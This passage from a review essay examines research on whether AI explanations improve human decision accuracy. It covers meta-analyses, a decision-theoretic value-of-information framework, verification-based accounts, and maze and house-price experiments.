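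The adaptive explanations showed both sides when the AI was unsure, which the researchers hoped would make people more sceptical at the right moments. Participants did agree with the AI less often on low-confidence cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who doubted the AI still had to solve the problem themselves, and that the explanations didn't help them spot mistakes the AI made with high confidence. The AI was also right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so someone who became equally sceptical of all 25 would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

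The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw the top-answer explanation were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence score. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see. They suggest that participants learned from these mistakes to rely on the AI less. Afterwards, 30% of participants who judged book reviews wrote that they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

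That may explain why people resisted the AI on book reviews, but it doesn't explain why explanations helped them do so, because the confidence-only group saw the same mistakes and got the same feedback. Perhaps the highlighted words made obvious mistakes more obvious. The exception also rests on only eight reviews, so a 5% improvement is less than half a review per person.

The written accounts suggest how people used the explanations. Of those who had seen one, 42% mentioned using it, often without saying how. Nine per cent said it helped them skim the text, and 5% described using it to check the AI's reasoning. People don't always report everything they do, but 5% is low, given that the case for explanations depends on people using them to check the AI. Skimming might have saved time, but the researchers did not set out to measure that.

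The participants were crowdworkers doing tasks that need no special training, and the explanations were only highlights or short arguments. Seeing the AI's recommendation first may also have anchored their judgement. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest showing the AI's view only after the person has answered.

### Pooling the experiments

Three meta-analyses help show whether these results are typical. Schemmer and colleagues published the first. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered a much wider range of experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) updated Schemmer and colleagues' narrower comparison with more data.

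All three report results as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.2 is a difference of 2 percentage points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Schemmer and colleagues | Vaccaro and colleagues | Haag |
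|---|---|---|---|
| Papers included | 9 | 74 | 27 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AI help with explanations, compared with AI help without | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | not measured directly | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. In the second row, Schemmer and colleagues and Haag count only AI help that came with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues count AI help with or without them. AI advice clearly helps people on average, but explanations account for little of the benefit.

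Schemmer and colleagues started with 393 articles found up to February 2022. They kept experiments in which people chose from a fixed set of answers, different participants saw different kinds of help, and the researchers reported average accuracy with enough detail to calculate its spread. The experiments also had to include a group working without AI. The nine remaining articles contained 44 experimental treatments, which Schemmer and colleagues call "studies". Only 11 comparisons, with 999 participants, were between recommendations with and without explanations.

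Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation. Bansal and colleagues showed a confidence score in every AI condition, so their experiments are excluded from the comparison. Two of the 11 remaining comparisons tested only confidence scores. Leaving those two out, and keeping the relative weights of the others, raises the average from 0.07 to about 0.09, so the choice of definition hardly affects the result.

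Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included experiments on any kind of task if the researchers had measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers that qualified described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. Later papers sometimes refer to these as "370 studies", but an experiment with several conditions or measures can produce several effect sizes.

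Their main result is that the pairs did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). For decisions, the shortfall was 0.27. For creative tasks such as writing, the pairs did better than either alone by 0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared effect sizes from conditions with and without explanations. On average, pairs of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.25 with explanations (142 effect sizes) and 0.21 without (228 effect sizes), a difference that was not statistically significant. The pairs did better than people working alone by similar amounts, 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to other factors,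 such as the type of task and how the person and the AI divide it.

This advice goes further than the comparison supports. The conditions with explanations often come from different experiments than those without, so the tasks, participants and AI systems also differ. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, a real benefit could disappear from the comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues also say they had too few studies to test whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than others. Schemmer and colleagues had far less data, but their method suits the question better because they made each comparison within a single experiment.

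Haag used the same approach with 68 comparisons and 7,706 participants. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues, he counted confidence scores as part of the condition without explanations, so his analysis could include experiments like Bansal's. Explanations had a statistically significant but small average effect of 0.09 standard deviations. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of this size would raise it from 70% to 70.9%.

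Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear randomisation or unexplained exclusions of participants. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Excluding only the high-risk studies lowers the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. So if the explanations in these experiments improved accuracy at all, the average gain was probably about a percentage point or less.

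### What an average can hide

Explanations can change people's decisions even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Carton and colleagues highlighted the passages or words that made an online comment seem toxic. Accuracy was between 51.8% and 52.6% with the highlights, compared with 52.5% for recommendations alone. But people who saw highlights tended to miss more toxic comments and to flag fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suspect that these people paid less attention to the rest of the comment. A website's moderators might care a great deal about that change.

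The gains and losses from explanations may cancel out with one AI but not with another. In the 100-case example, the same explanations would have improved decisions with a more accurate AI and worsened them with a less accurate one.

Explanations may also help in some experiments and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues' prediction interval, the estimated range of true effects to expect in new experiments, runs from −0.59 to 0.74. At the lower end, explanations would make decisions much worse, and at the upper end they would help about as much as AI advice usually does. The largest positive effect in their data came from an experiment in which people chose insulin doses and saw similar past cases, but that group had only 15 people. The most negative effect came from Alufaisan and colleagues' task on reoffending.

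With more data, the effects seem to vary less between experiments. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons, the average hardly moved, and the share of the variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. This suggests that most of the experiments found similarly small effects and a few found very different ones. The type of explanation did not account for the differences, as the effects of the three types did not differ significantly from one another. Haag found effects of 0.11 for feature-importance explanations, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the case that would have changed the AI's answer.

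The task might matter more. Lai and colleagues note in their survey that the decisions researchers study differ in risk, subjectivity and required expertise. Vaccaro and colleagues could not separate all of these factors, but they found that people's own skill made a large difference to how well human-AI pairs performed. On average, the pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

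Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI by itself. When identifying birds in photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations might be most useful to people who know enough to evaluate them, and an average across many tasks would hide that difference. The meta-analyses do not test this directly.

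They also don't show why explanations usually fail to help. One possibility, examined in a decision-theoretic re-analysis of some of these experiments, is that the explanations contained little that people could have used. Fok and Weld suggest another, that explanations help only if they make the AI's answer easier to check.

Most of this evidence also comes from older technology. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, and Haag's comparison, though published in 2026, covers only feature-importance, example-based and counterfactual explanations. Today's language models can write rationales instead, and later experiments have tested whether these work better. The closest equivalent in the older work is the short arguments that Bansal and colleagues wrote for LSAT questions. These were fluent and specific to each question, but people who read them did no better than those who saw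 only a confidence score. The researchers had written an argument for every answer, right or wrong, so participants could find a plausible case for the AI's choice even when it was mistaken.

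## What can an explanation tell a person that the recommendation does not?

An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives the person a reason to act differently in some cases. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) builds on this idea by measuring how much an explanation improves decisions on a particular task. It also estimates the largest improvement the explanation could have produced. Comparing the two helps distinguish explanations that contained little useful information from explanations that people failed to use.

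### The value of information

The framework comes from statistical decision theory. A decision task has four parts:

- the state *s*, a fact the person doesn't know when deciding, such as whether a patient has a disease
- the actions *a* to choose from, such as treating the patient or not
- a utility function *u*(*a*, *s*), which gives each action a score in each state
- the probability of each state before any evidence comes in

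A signal is whatever someone can observe before acting. In AI-assisted decisions, it can include the features of the case (*X*), such as the words of a review or the contents of a scan, as well as the recommendation (*Ŷ*) and the explanation (*Z*).

To work out what a signal *V* is worth, Guo, Ustun and Hullman imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each possible observation goes with each state. For every observation *v*, this reasoner calculates the probability of each state and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The resulting average score is the rational benchmark:

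*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [ highest expected *u*(*a*, *s*) for any action *a*, given *V* = *v* ]

Without a signal, the ideal reasoner has to pick the same action every time, which gives a baseline score of *R*(∅). The value of information is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅), where *R*(*V*) is the ideal reasoner's average score with the signal. *R*(*V*) is also the upper limit on the average score of a person with the same signal.

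### Two doctors and a scan

Suppose a scan can show two signs, B1 and B2, and a patient's history can include a fact, A. Each is present in half of patients, independently of the others. A patient has the disease if B1 is present, or if B2 and A are both present, so 62.5% of patients have it.

The AI uses only the scan, and it recommends "disease" if it finds either sign. It is wrong only for patients who have B2 but neither B1 nor A. They are one in eight of all patients, so the AI is right 87.5% of the time.

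The first doctor knows whether A is present but cannot read the scan. With only the recommendation, she also gets 87.5% right, and knowing whether A is present doesn't help her. If the AI recommends "disease" and A is absent, the chance of disease is still two in three, so her best choice is still to follow the recommendation. But if an explanation names the signs the AI found, she can overrule it when B2 is the only sign and A is absent, and she then gets every case right.

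The second doctor knows A and reads scans perfectly. He gets every case right without the AI, so an explanation cannot improve his decisions.

| What the person can use | Best possible accuracy | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 0 |
| A | 62.5% | 0 |
| Recommendation | 87.5% | 25 points |
| Recommendation and A | 87.5% | 25 points |
| Recommendation and names of the signs | 87.5% | 25 points |
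| Recommendation, names of the signs, and A | 100% | 37.5 points |
| The scan itself and A | 100% | 37.5 points |

Neither A nor the names of the signs improves on the recommendation alone, but together they remove all its mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines a signal's marginal value as what it adds to the information someone already has. The paper proves that this can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of what the signal is worth alone. A developer therefore can't judge an explanation without knowing what its reader already knows.

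In this example, a confidence score would work as well as the explanation. The AI's "disease" recommendation is certain to be right if B1 is present and has a 50% chance of being right if B2 is the only sign, so the first doctor could infer the signs that matter from the score. The score would not be enough if a third sign, B3, indicated disease only in patients *without* A. A scan with only B2 and a scan with only B3 would both get a score of 50%, and she would need to know which sign was present. An explanation can be more useful than a good confidence score when cases with the same score require different decisions. This may be part of why explanations added so little in Bansal's experiments, where everyone who had the AI's help also saw a score.

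### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo, Ustun and Hullman's Proposition 1 concerns explanations that software computes only from the features and the recommendation. They prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

For a given set of features and a given recommendation, the explanation is the same whether or not the patient has the disease, so seeing it cannot change the probability of disease. The best action and the expected score therefore stay the same too. Decision theorists call such an explanation a "garbling" of the features and recommendation, meaning a processed version that can lose information but cannot add any. This proof does not apply if the explanation also draws on information the doctor never had, such as an old test result that the AI looked up.

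Proposition 1 implies that if explanations help people, it is because people differ from the ideal reasoner. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, because the same reasoning applies to recommendations. The AI computes its recommendation from the features, so an ideal reasoner who has those features doesn't need the recommendation either. Yet the meta-analyses found that AI advice clearly improves people's decisions on average.

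People differ from the framework's ideal reasoner in several ways. Like the first doctor, they may never see the features that the AI used. They may also see the features but miss something, as when a tired radiologist overlooks a shadow. And they rarely know how features and outcomes are related across thousands of cases, which an AI learns from its training data and the framework assumes the ideal reasoner already knows.

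Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner who could benefit from an explanation. The first sees the features only imprecisely, and an explanation can help if it is easier to interpret than the features themselves. The second knows the probabilities but chooses erratically, perhaps for lack of time. This person could use the explanation to estimate how likely the recommendation is to be right, and rely on the AI to that degree. For example, they could check whether the highlighted features are ones they would have considered important.

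Someone who knows nothing about how the features relate to the outcome cannot do this. To help that person, the explanation has to include direct information about the answer, such as a confidence score. Many people judging whether hotel reviews are fake may be close to this position, since without help they do about as well as chance.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish three values, which researchers can measure at different stages. *D* stands for the decisions people make without the explanation.

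| | Calculation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | Past cases with known outcomes |
| Human-complementary value | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*D*) | People's decisions without the explanation |
| Behavioral value | People's average score with the explanation, minus their average score without it | A randomised experiment |

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the details of each case. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every kind of explanation. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* therefore advises researchers that a task is a poor test of any explanation if an ideal reasoner gains little from those details.

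The human-complementary value is the part of this that people's decisions don't already capture. To find it, the researchers give the decisions to the ideal reasoner as a signal. This measures the information in the decisions rather than their accuracy. If someone was always wrong, their *D* would be worth as much as that of someone who was always right, because the ideal reasoner could reverse each answer.

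The theoretic value in the scan example is 37.5 points for both doctors. The human-complementary value is 12.5 points for the first doctor and zero for the second. The behavioral value for the first doctor is also 12.5 points if she uses the explanation well, but it could be negative. For example, her accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 75% if the explanation made her overrule every "disease" recommendation for patients without A.

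Amin and colleagues similarly describe the real benefit of AI advice as its marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly. They focus on people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know when both rest on the same evidence. These people count that evidence twice, so even informative advice can make their decisions worse. Their model concerns recommendations, but explanations could have the same effect. A doctor who has already noticed a shadow on a scan might become too confident when the AI highlights it.

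Guo, Ustun and Hullman also calculate how much of the human-complementary value the explanation provides by itself, *R*(*D*, *Z*) − *R*(*D*). This measure can be zero even for an explanation that could correct all of a person's mistakes, as it is for the first doctor. Without the explanation, she always copies the AI, so her decisions don't depend on what she knows about A. Combining those decisions with the names of the signs gives 87.5%, no better than before.

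If the hospital's data include A, the total human-complementary value still shows 12.5 points to gain. But if only the doctor knows A, an analyst would find nothing to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest using people's decisions as a stand-in for such private knowledge, but this works only if people already act on what they know. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation would be useless to someone with knowledge they have not yet been able to apply.

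They also used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate these values for a medical task, deciding whether a patient with possible heart problems should have an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scored 0.5. The features were worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score, and the human decisions captured almost none of this. However, the researchers generated those decisions by applying a fixed rule to written radiology reports. No doctor had made them, so the result is weak evidence of how much a radiologist facing this choice would miss.

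### Why explanations seemed to help with fake reviews but not sentiment

Guo, Ustun and Hullman used the framework to re-analyse Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake reviews and Bansal's experiments on judging whether reviews were positive or negative. In Lai and Tan's experiment, highlighting influential words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over the recommendation alone (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). In Bansal's experiments, the effects of the four kinds of explanation ranged from −2 points to +1.

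Guo, Ustun and Hullman attribute the difference to people having much more to learn about fake reviews. Without explanations, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. The highlights and similar examples contained between 26% and 39% of the value that those decisions missed. On sentiment, the explanations contained almost none of it. The researchers conclude that their method would have predicted the disappointing sentiment results before anyone ran the experiment.

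But Lai and Tan also included a condition that highlighted words at random, and it raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights can't have helped people find the important words. The real highlights raised accuracy by only 3 points more, and the two intervals overlap.

People may simply have followed the AI more often when its advice came with something that looked like an explanation. Lai and Tan found an accuracy of roughly 62% with the recommendation alone, which people could have matched by copying the AI's answer on a random 30% of reviews. With real highlights, accuracy was about 72%, which they could have matched by copying it on 58%. The re-analysis shows that there was more to gain on fake reviews, but it does not show that people gained it by using the information in the explanations.

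The ceiling also depends partly on how Guo, Ustun and Hullman grouped the reviews. Every review is different, so an ideal reasoner given the full text could memorise all the answers. To prevent this, they calculated probabilities for groups of similar reviews. They also had to recreate Lai and Tan's explanations, because the published data did not include the ones participants saw.

People may not use the information in an explanation, even when it is useful. In another demonstration, Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human auditor, had to judge whether a language model's training data included toxic comments, using descriptions of patterns inside that model. Three descriptions contained nearly all the information needed, but they improved judgements by only 2 points. Five descriptions improved them by 4.

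### Highlighting what the person has missed

If people and AI use different information, an explanation could focus on what the person has overlooked. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for overlooked information in an experiment on fake videos. Participants estimated the chance that a video was fake, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. Of seven video features, people could have gained most by making better use of a flickering face, which the AI already used well.

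Seeing the AI's prediction did little to fix this. In a later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that people's first judgements captured about 15% of the available value and the AI's predictions about 65%. After people saw those predictions, their judgements captured only about 30%. An explanation that pointed out the flicker might have helped, but neither paper tested one on this task.

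Guo, Wu and colleagues instead tested the idea on house prices. They started from SHAP, a common feature-importance explanation. SHAP takes the difference between the AI's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the features. To calculate each feature's share, it adds the features in every possible order and averages how much that feature changes the prediction. For example, it might show that having no fireplace lowered the predicted price of a house by $13,300.

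Their version, ILIV-SHAP, divides up a different quantity: how much the AI's prediction adds to what the person already knows. For a prediction *v* and a person's own guess *d*, this is

best expected score using *d* and *v* − best expected score using *d* alone

averaged over the cases where the AI predicts *v*. A feature can have a large effect on the price but a low ILIV-SHAP score, if people generally take it into account themselves. To calculate the scores, the researchers first had to collect guesses from other people working without the AI.

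The researchers recruited 421 Americans online. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and could revise each estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of every house, but the researchers relabelled two of them, the year of remodelling and the rating for materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their values so people could not tell what they meant.

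One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Participants saw no explanation, a SHAP table, or a SHAP table with the highest-scoring ILIV-SHAP features highlighted.

The next table shows how much the AI's help reduced people's errors, in percentage points of the sale price. For a $200,000 house, a 6-point reduction would bring the estimate $12,000 closer to the sale price.

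| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI using all six features | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |
| AI using four features | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

With the first AI, the highlights improved estimates by about one point more than no explanation did. Ordinary SHAP made no difference. This supports the idea that an explanation works better when it focuses on what people have missed.

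In the second row, however, the highlights made the AI's help about one point less effective. Averaged across the two AIs, people with highlights did almost the same as people with no explanation. The second AI had no information that participants couldn't see, so its highlights may have drawn attention to information they had already used. That would fit the theory, but the experiment didn't test why the highlights didn't help.

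Guo, Wu and colleagues also expected people to benefit more from the AI with more new information. Its overall advantage was small (6.24 points against 5.96) and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.555). The advantage appeared only in the condition with highlights. In the other two conditions, people improved slightly more with the other AI, which used four features.

The uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows. The reported intervals match a calculation that treats every revised estimate as independent, although each participant made 12. If some people habitually trust the AI more than others, each person's 12 revisions will resemble one another and provide less evidence than 12 revisions by different people.

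The experiment also set participants one goal and judged them by another, which Hullman criticises in other experiments. Participants' bonuses depended on the square of their error in dollars, which gives expensive houses much more weight, but the main results are in percentages. Someone who sensibly concentrated on the expensive houses could look worse in percentage terms.

Guo, Wu and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because they created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features. In a hospital, finding such gaps would require a large set of doctors' unaided decisions with known outcomes, and different doctors might miss different things.

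### Counting bits instead

Other researchers use information theory, the mathematics of communication, to measure how much information an explanation carries, regardless of what anyone will do with it. The basic unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, study how information gets from the model into the explanation. Methods such as LIME repeatedly hide parts of the input and record how the model's output changes. Each such query yields a limited number of bits. Finding which *k* of *d* features matter takes

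log₂ (number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*)

bits, or about 44 bits to find the ten most important words out of 100. If the queries together supply less than this, no method can reliably identify the right words, however much computing power it has. Dividing an image into smaller pieces increases the number of bits required, so a more detailed explanation can be less reliable.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) presents a related result, that an explanation much simpler than the model must sometimes disagree with it. Both results are about how faithful an explanation is to the model, not how useful it is to a person. An explanation that names two signs on a scan leaves out nearly everything about how a neural network detects them, but it gives the first doctor all the information she needs.

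In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) treat an explanation as a channel for information. They measure how much information it shares with the input, which they call relevance, and with the answer, which they call informativeness. The explanations they tested included ones ChatGPT wrote about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other.

To estimate the scores, the researchers first converted the texts into lists of numbers, and the results depended heavily on which model did this. The relevance of the same rationales was 2.88 nats (about 4.2 bits) with OpenAI's model and 0 with RoBERTa. Their informativeness was close to zero with both, although the researchers had given ChatGPT the answer and asked it to explain why that answer was right. No people made decisions in the study, so it can't show whether higher scores mean more useful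 explanations.

Even an exact count of the bits an explanation provides may not show how much it improves decisions. Amin and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no question, the value of information equals the number of bits (up to a choice of units) when people state a probability and receive a logarithmic score for it. When people are scored only on whether their decision was right, the two can differ. In the scan example, someone who has the recommendation but doesn't know A gains about 0.24 bits of information about the disease, on average, from the names of the signs. This person's accuracy doesn't improve, because following the AI is still at least as good as overruling it in every case. The first doctor, who knows A, gains about 0.34 bits from the same names and can then correct every remaining mistake.

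## When does an explanation help a person catch the AI's mistakes?

People may not use an explanation even when it contains what they need. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation, which means checking whether it is correct with less effort than solving the case unaided.

### Solving and checking

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI highlights the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick. Because the person can check each path, they have to solve only the mazes that the AI gets wrong,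 so the pair can do better than either alone, even if the AI is weaker than the person.

Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors it used, with a weight for each. Even if the list describes the AI perfectly, nobody can use it to work out what the defendant will do. At best, an explanation like this might expose a glaring flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely happens, because an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices that reason may reject a correct answer.

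The same kind of explanation can let a person verify the AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to check the AI's answer. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Verification is also a matter of degree. Even in the maze, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a path would save enough work to be useful. They then imagine asking which of three exits is nearest. They predict that a path to the AI's chosen exit would help little, because the person would still have to find paths to the other two, but that the shortest paths to all three would be enough.

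*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports an experiment close to these cases, in which 264 people tried to find shortest paths in networks, and a companion experiment in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. This is encouraging for the 90% path, but the paper's rationale is that gaps make people think harder, whereas Fok and Weld's is that a partial path makes checking easier.

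### A table with no exceptions

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they record whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI achieved complementary performance.

| | Enabled verification | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary performance | 5 | 0 |
| Complementary performance, but also without explanations | 0 | 3 |
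| No complementary performance | 0 | 21 |

The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the AI. Fok and Weld mark the three results in the middle row with a star. Two are Bansal's experiments on sentiment and LSAT questions, and the third is an image-classification task that used similar images as explanations.

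A perfect fit would be strong evidence if someone had judged whether each explanation enabled verification without knowing the experiment's result. Fok and Weld don't say that anyone did this, and both had worked on Bansal's experiments. Some of their judgements could have gone the other way. They count rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts as enabling verification in one experiment but not in another, where people couldn't interact with the AI. They also say the LSAT explanations don't enable it, although a careful reader can check a logical argument step by step.

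Fok and Weld mention a criterion that researchers could apply in advance, which the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos called demonstrability. A problem is demonstrable when a group member with the right answer can convince the others. The group must share a system of concepts, such as mathematics, and have enough information to solve the problem. The member with the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to recognise that it is correct. Scoring each task on these conditions before looking at the results would be a much better test of the theory.

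The starred results show that a person and an AI can achieve complementary performance without verification, for example when the person uses a confidence score to decide when to be careful. This doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, whose claim is about what explanations add. They also accept that an explanation can sometimes help by exposing an egregious error, and cite the image-classification experiment as an example, though their table lists its benefit as unclear. If exposing some errors counts as verification, so does almost anything that helps people spot mistakes, and the theory becomes hard to refute. Researchers can avoid this by directly varying how much effort checking takes.

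### Making checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report five studies with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat overreliance as a choice. A person can solve the task, check the AI's answer, or accept that answer with no effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it saves a lot of effort. It should make little difference if the task is already easy, or if using the explanation is as much work as doing the task. People should also check more when a correct answer is worth more to them.

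Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze. The easy mazes were 10 squares across, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50. The "AI" was a simulation that the researchers set to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored in pilot studies. When it was wrong, the path it highlighted went through a wall.

In Study 1, some participants saw only the recommendation and others also saw the path. In Study 2, another group received the path as written directions ("left, up, right..."), which take much longer to follow. In Study 4, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, and the table converts them to odds ratios. For example, if half of people follow a wrong recommendation when they see the path, an odds ratio of 5.7 means about 85% follow it without the path.

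| Odds of following a wrong recommendation | Mazes | People | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, compared with highlighted path | Easy | 170 | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| | Medium | 170 | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| | Hard | 170 | 5.7 (2.4 to 16) |
| Written directions, compared with highlighted path | Medium | 170 | 5.1 (1.7 to 16) |
| | Hard | 170 | 5.1 (2.0 to 13) |
| 1 cent, compared with 50 cents | Hard | 114 | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

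On hard mazes, the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance, and it did so again in Study 4. Written directions contained the same information but worked no better than no explanation. This difference is good evidence for the cost-benefit account, although the researchers recruited the written-directions group separately and compared it with people from Study 1. On easy mazes, the interval for the path's effect is wide enough to include one as large as on hard mazes, so the results don't establish Vasconcelos and colleagues' conclusion that the path made no difference there.

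Study 3 made mistakes more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in this condition followed a wrong recommendation, but the condition had only 15 participants, who each saw three wrong recommendations. Such an explanation also seems to have little practical use, since a program that can detect where its path crosses a wall could correct its answer instead.

In Study 5, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only a recommendation and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so these differences amount to a cent or two.

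The mazes were an unusually favourable case because the simulated explanation always revealed the mistake. Real explanations may hide mistakes or be false themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tested the idea on questions about Wikipedia articles, with the answer highlighted in the text. They stopped two preregistered studies early because there didn't seem to be a large effect, and they don't report the results. They suspect that even their hard condition, with five paragraphs to read, was too easy because people could skim for keywords. That is plausible, but Fok and Weld expect highlighting to work when people look up a fact in a trusted text. If researchers judge a task too easy only after an explanation fails to help, any result can be made to fit the cost-benefit account.

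### What people already believe

Most decisions have no path to trace, so people have to judge an explanation by what they already know. Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI. Half used facts such as age and occupation to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half used an online biography to guess a person's profession. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's recommendations. Eight came with feature-importance explanations. The other eight came with the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, along with the AI's predictions and the true answers for those cases.

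| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature importance | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants overruled the AI for three reasons. Sometimes they had a strong intuition about the answer. One participant ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver, knowing that private hauling can pay well. Sometimes they disagreed with the explanation, for instance thinking it gave age too little weight. And sometimes they saw a sign that the AI was unreliable on that case.

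Feature importance seems to have weakened people's own intuitions. One participant said that the highlighted words made them "think less". Others found the highlights meaningless but followed the AI anyway. Chen and colleagues counted 78 cases where the AI was wrong and people saw feature importance. People had answered 31 of these correctly on their own, but only 16 after seeing the AI's advice. When people saw similar examples instead, the number of correct answers fell only from 38 to 34.

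The examples helped mainly by showing when the AI had been wrong before. In 23 of the cases where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong about both examples, and people answered 20 of these correctly. They answered only 14 of the other 55 correctly (25%), not much better than the 21% with feature importance. In the 130 cases where the AI's recommendation was right, it was never wrong about both examples, so errors on both were a very reliable warning.

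Although the warning didn't verify anything and left people to find the right answer themselves, it gave them information that was in neither the case nor the recommendation: the true outcomes of similar cases. A lack of such information may also explain why examples often fail to help. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin that found no advantage for examples over feature importance. It used only examples the AI had classified correctly, which could not have revealed that the AI was getting similar cases wrong.

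These results come from a small and unusual group in which most people had a graduate degree and nearly three-quarters either used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. No condition showed the recommendation alone or with a confidence score, which might have given the same warning with less reading. Participants also didn't recognise which explanations helped them. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature importance did better with examples.

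### How closely people look

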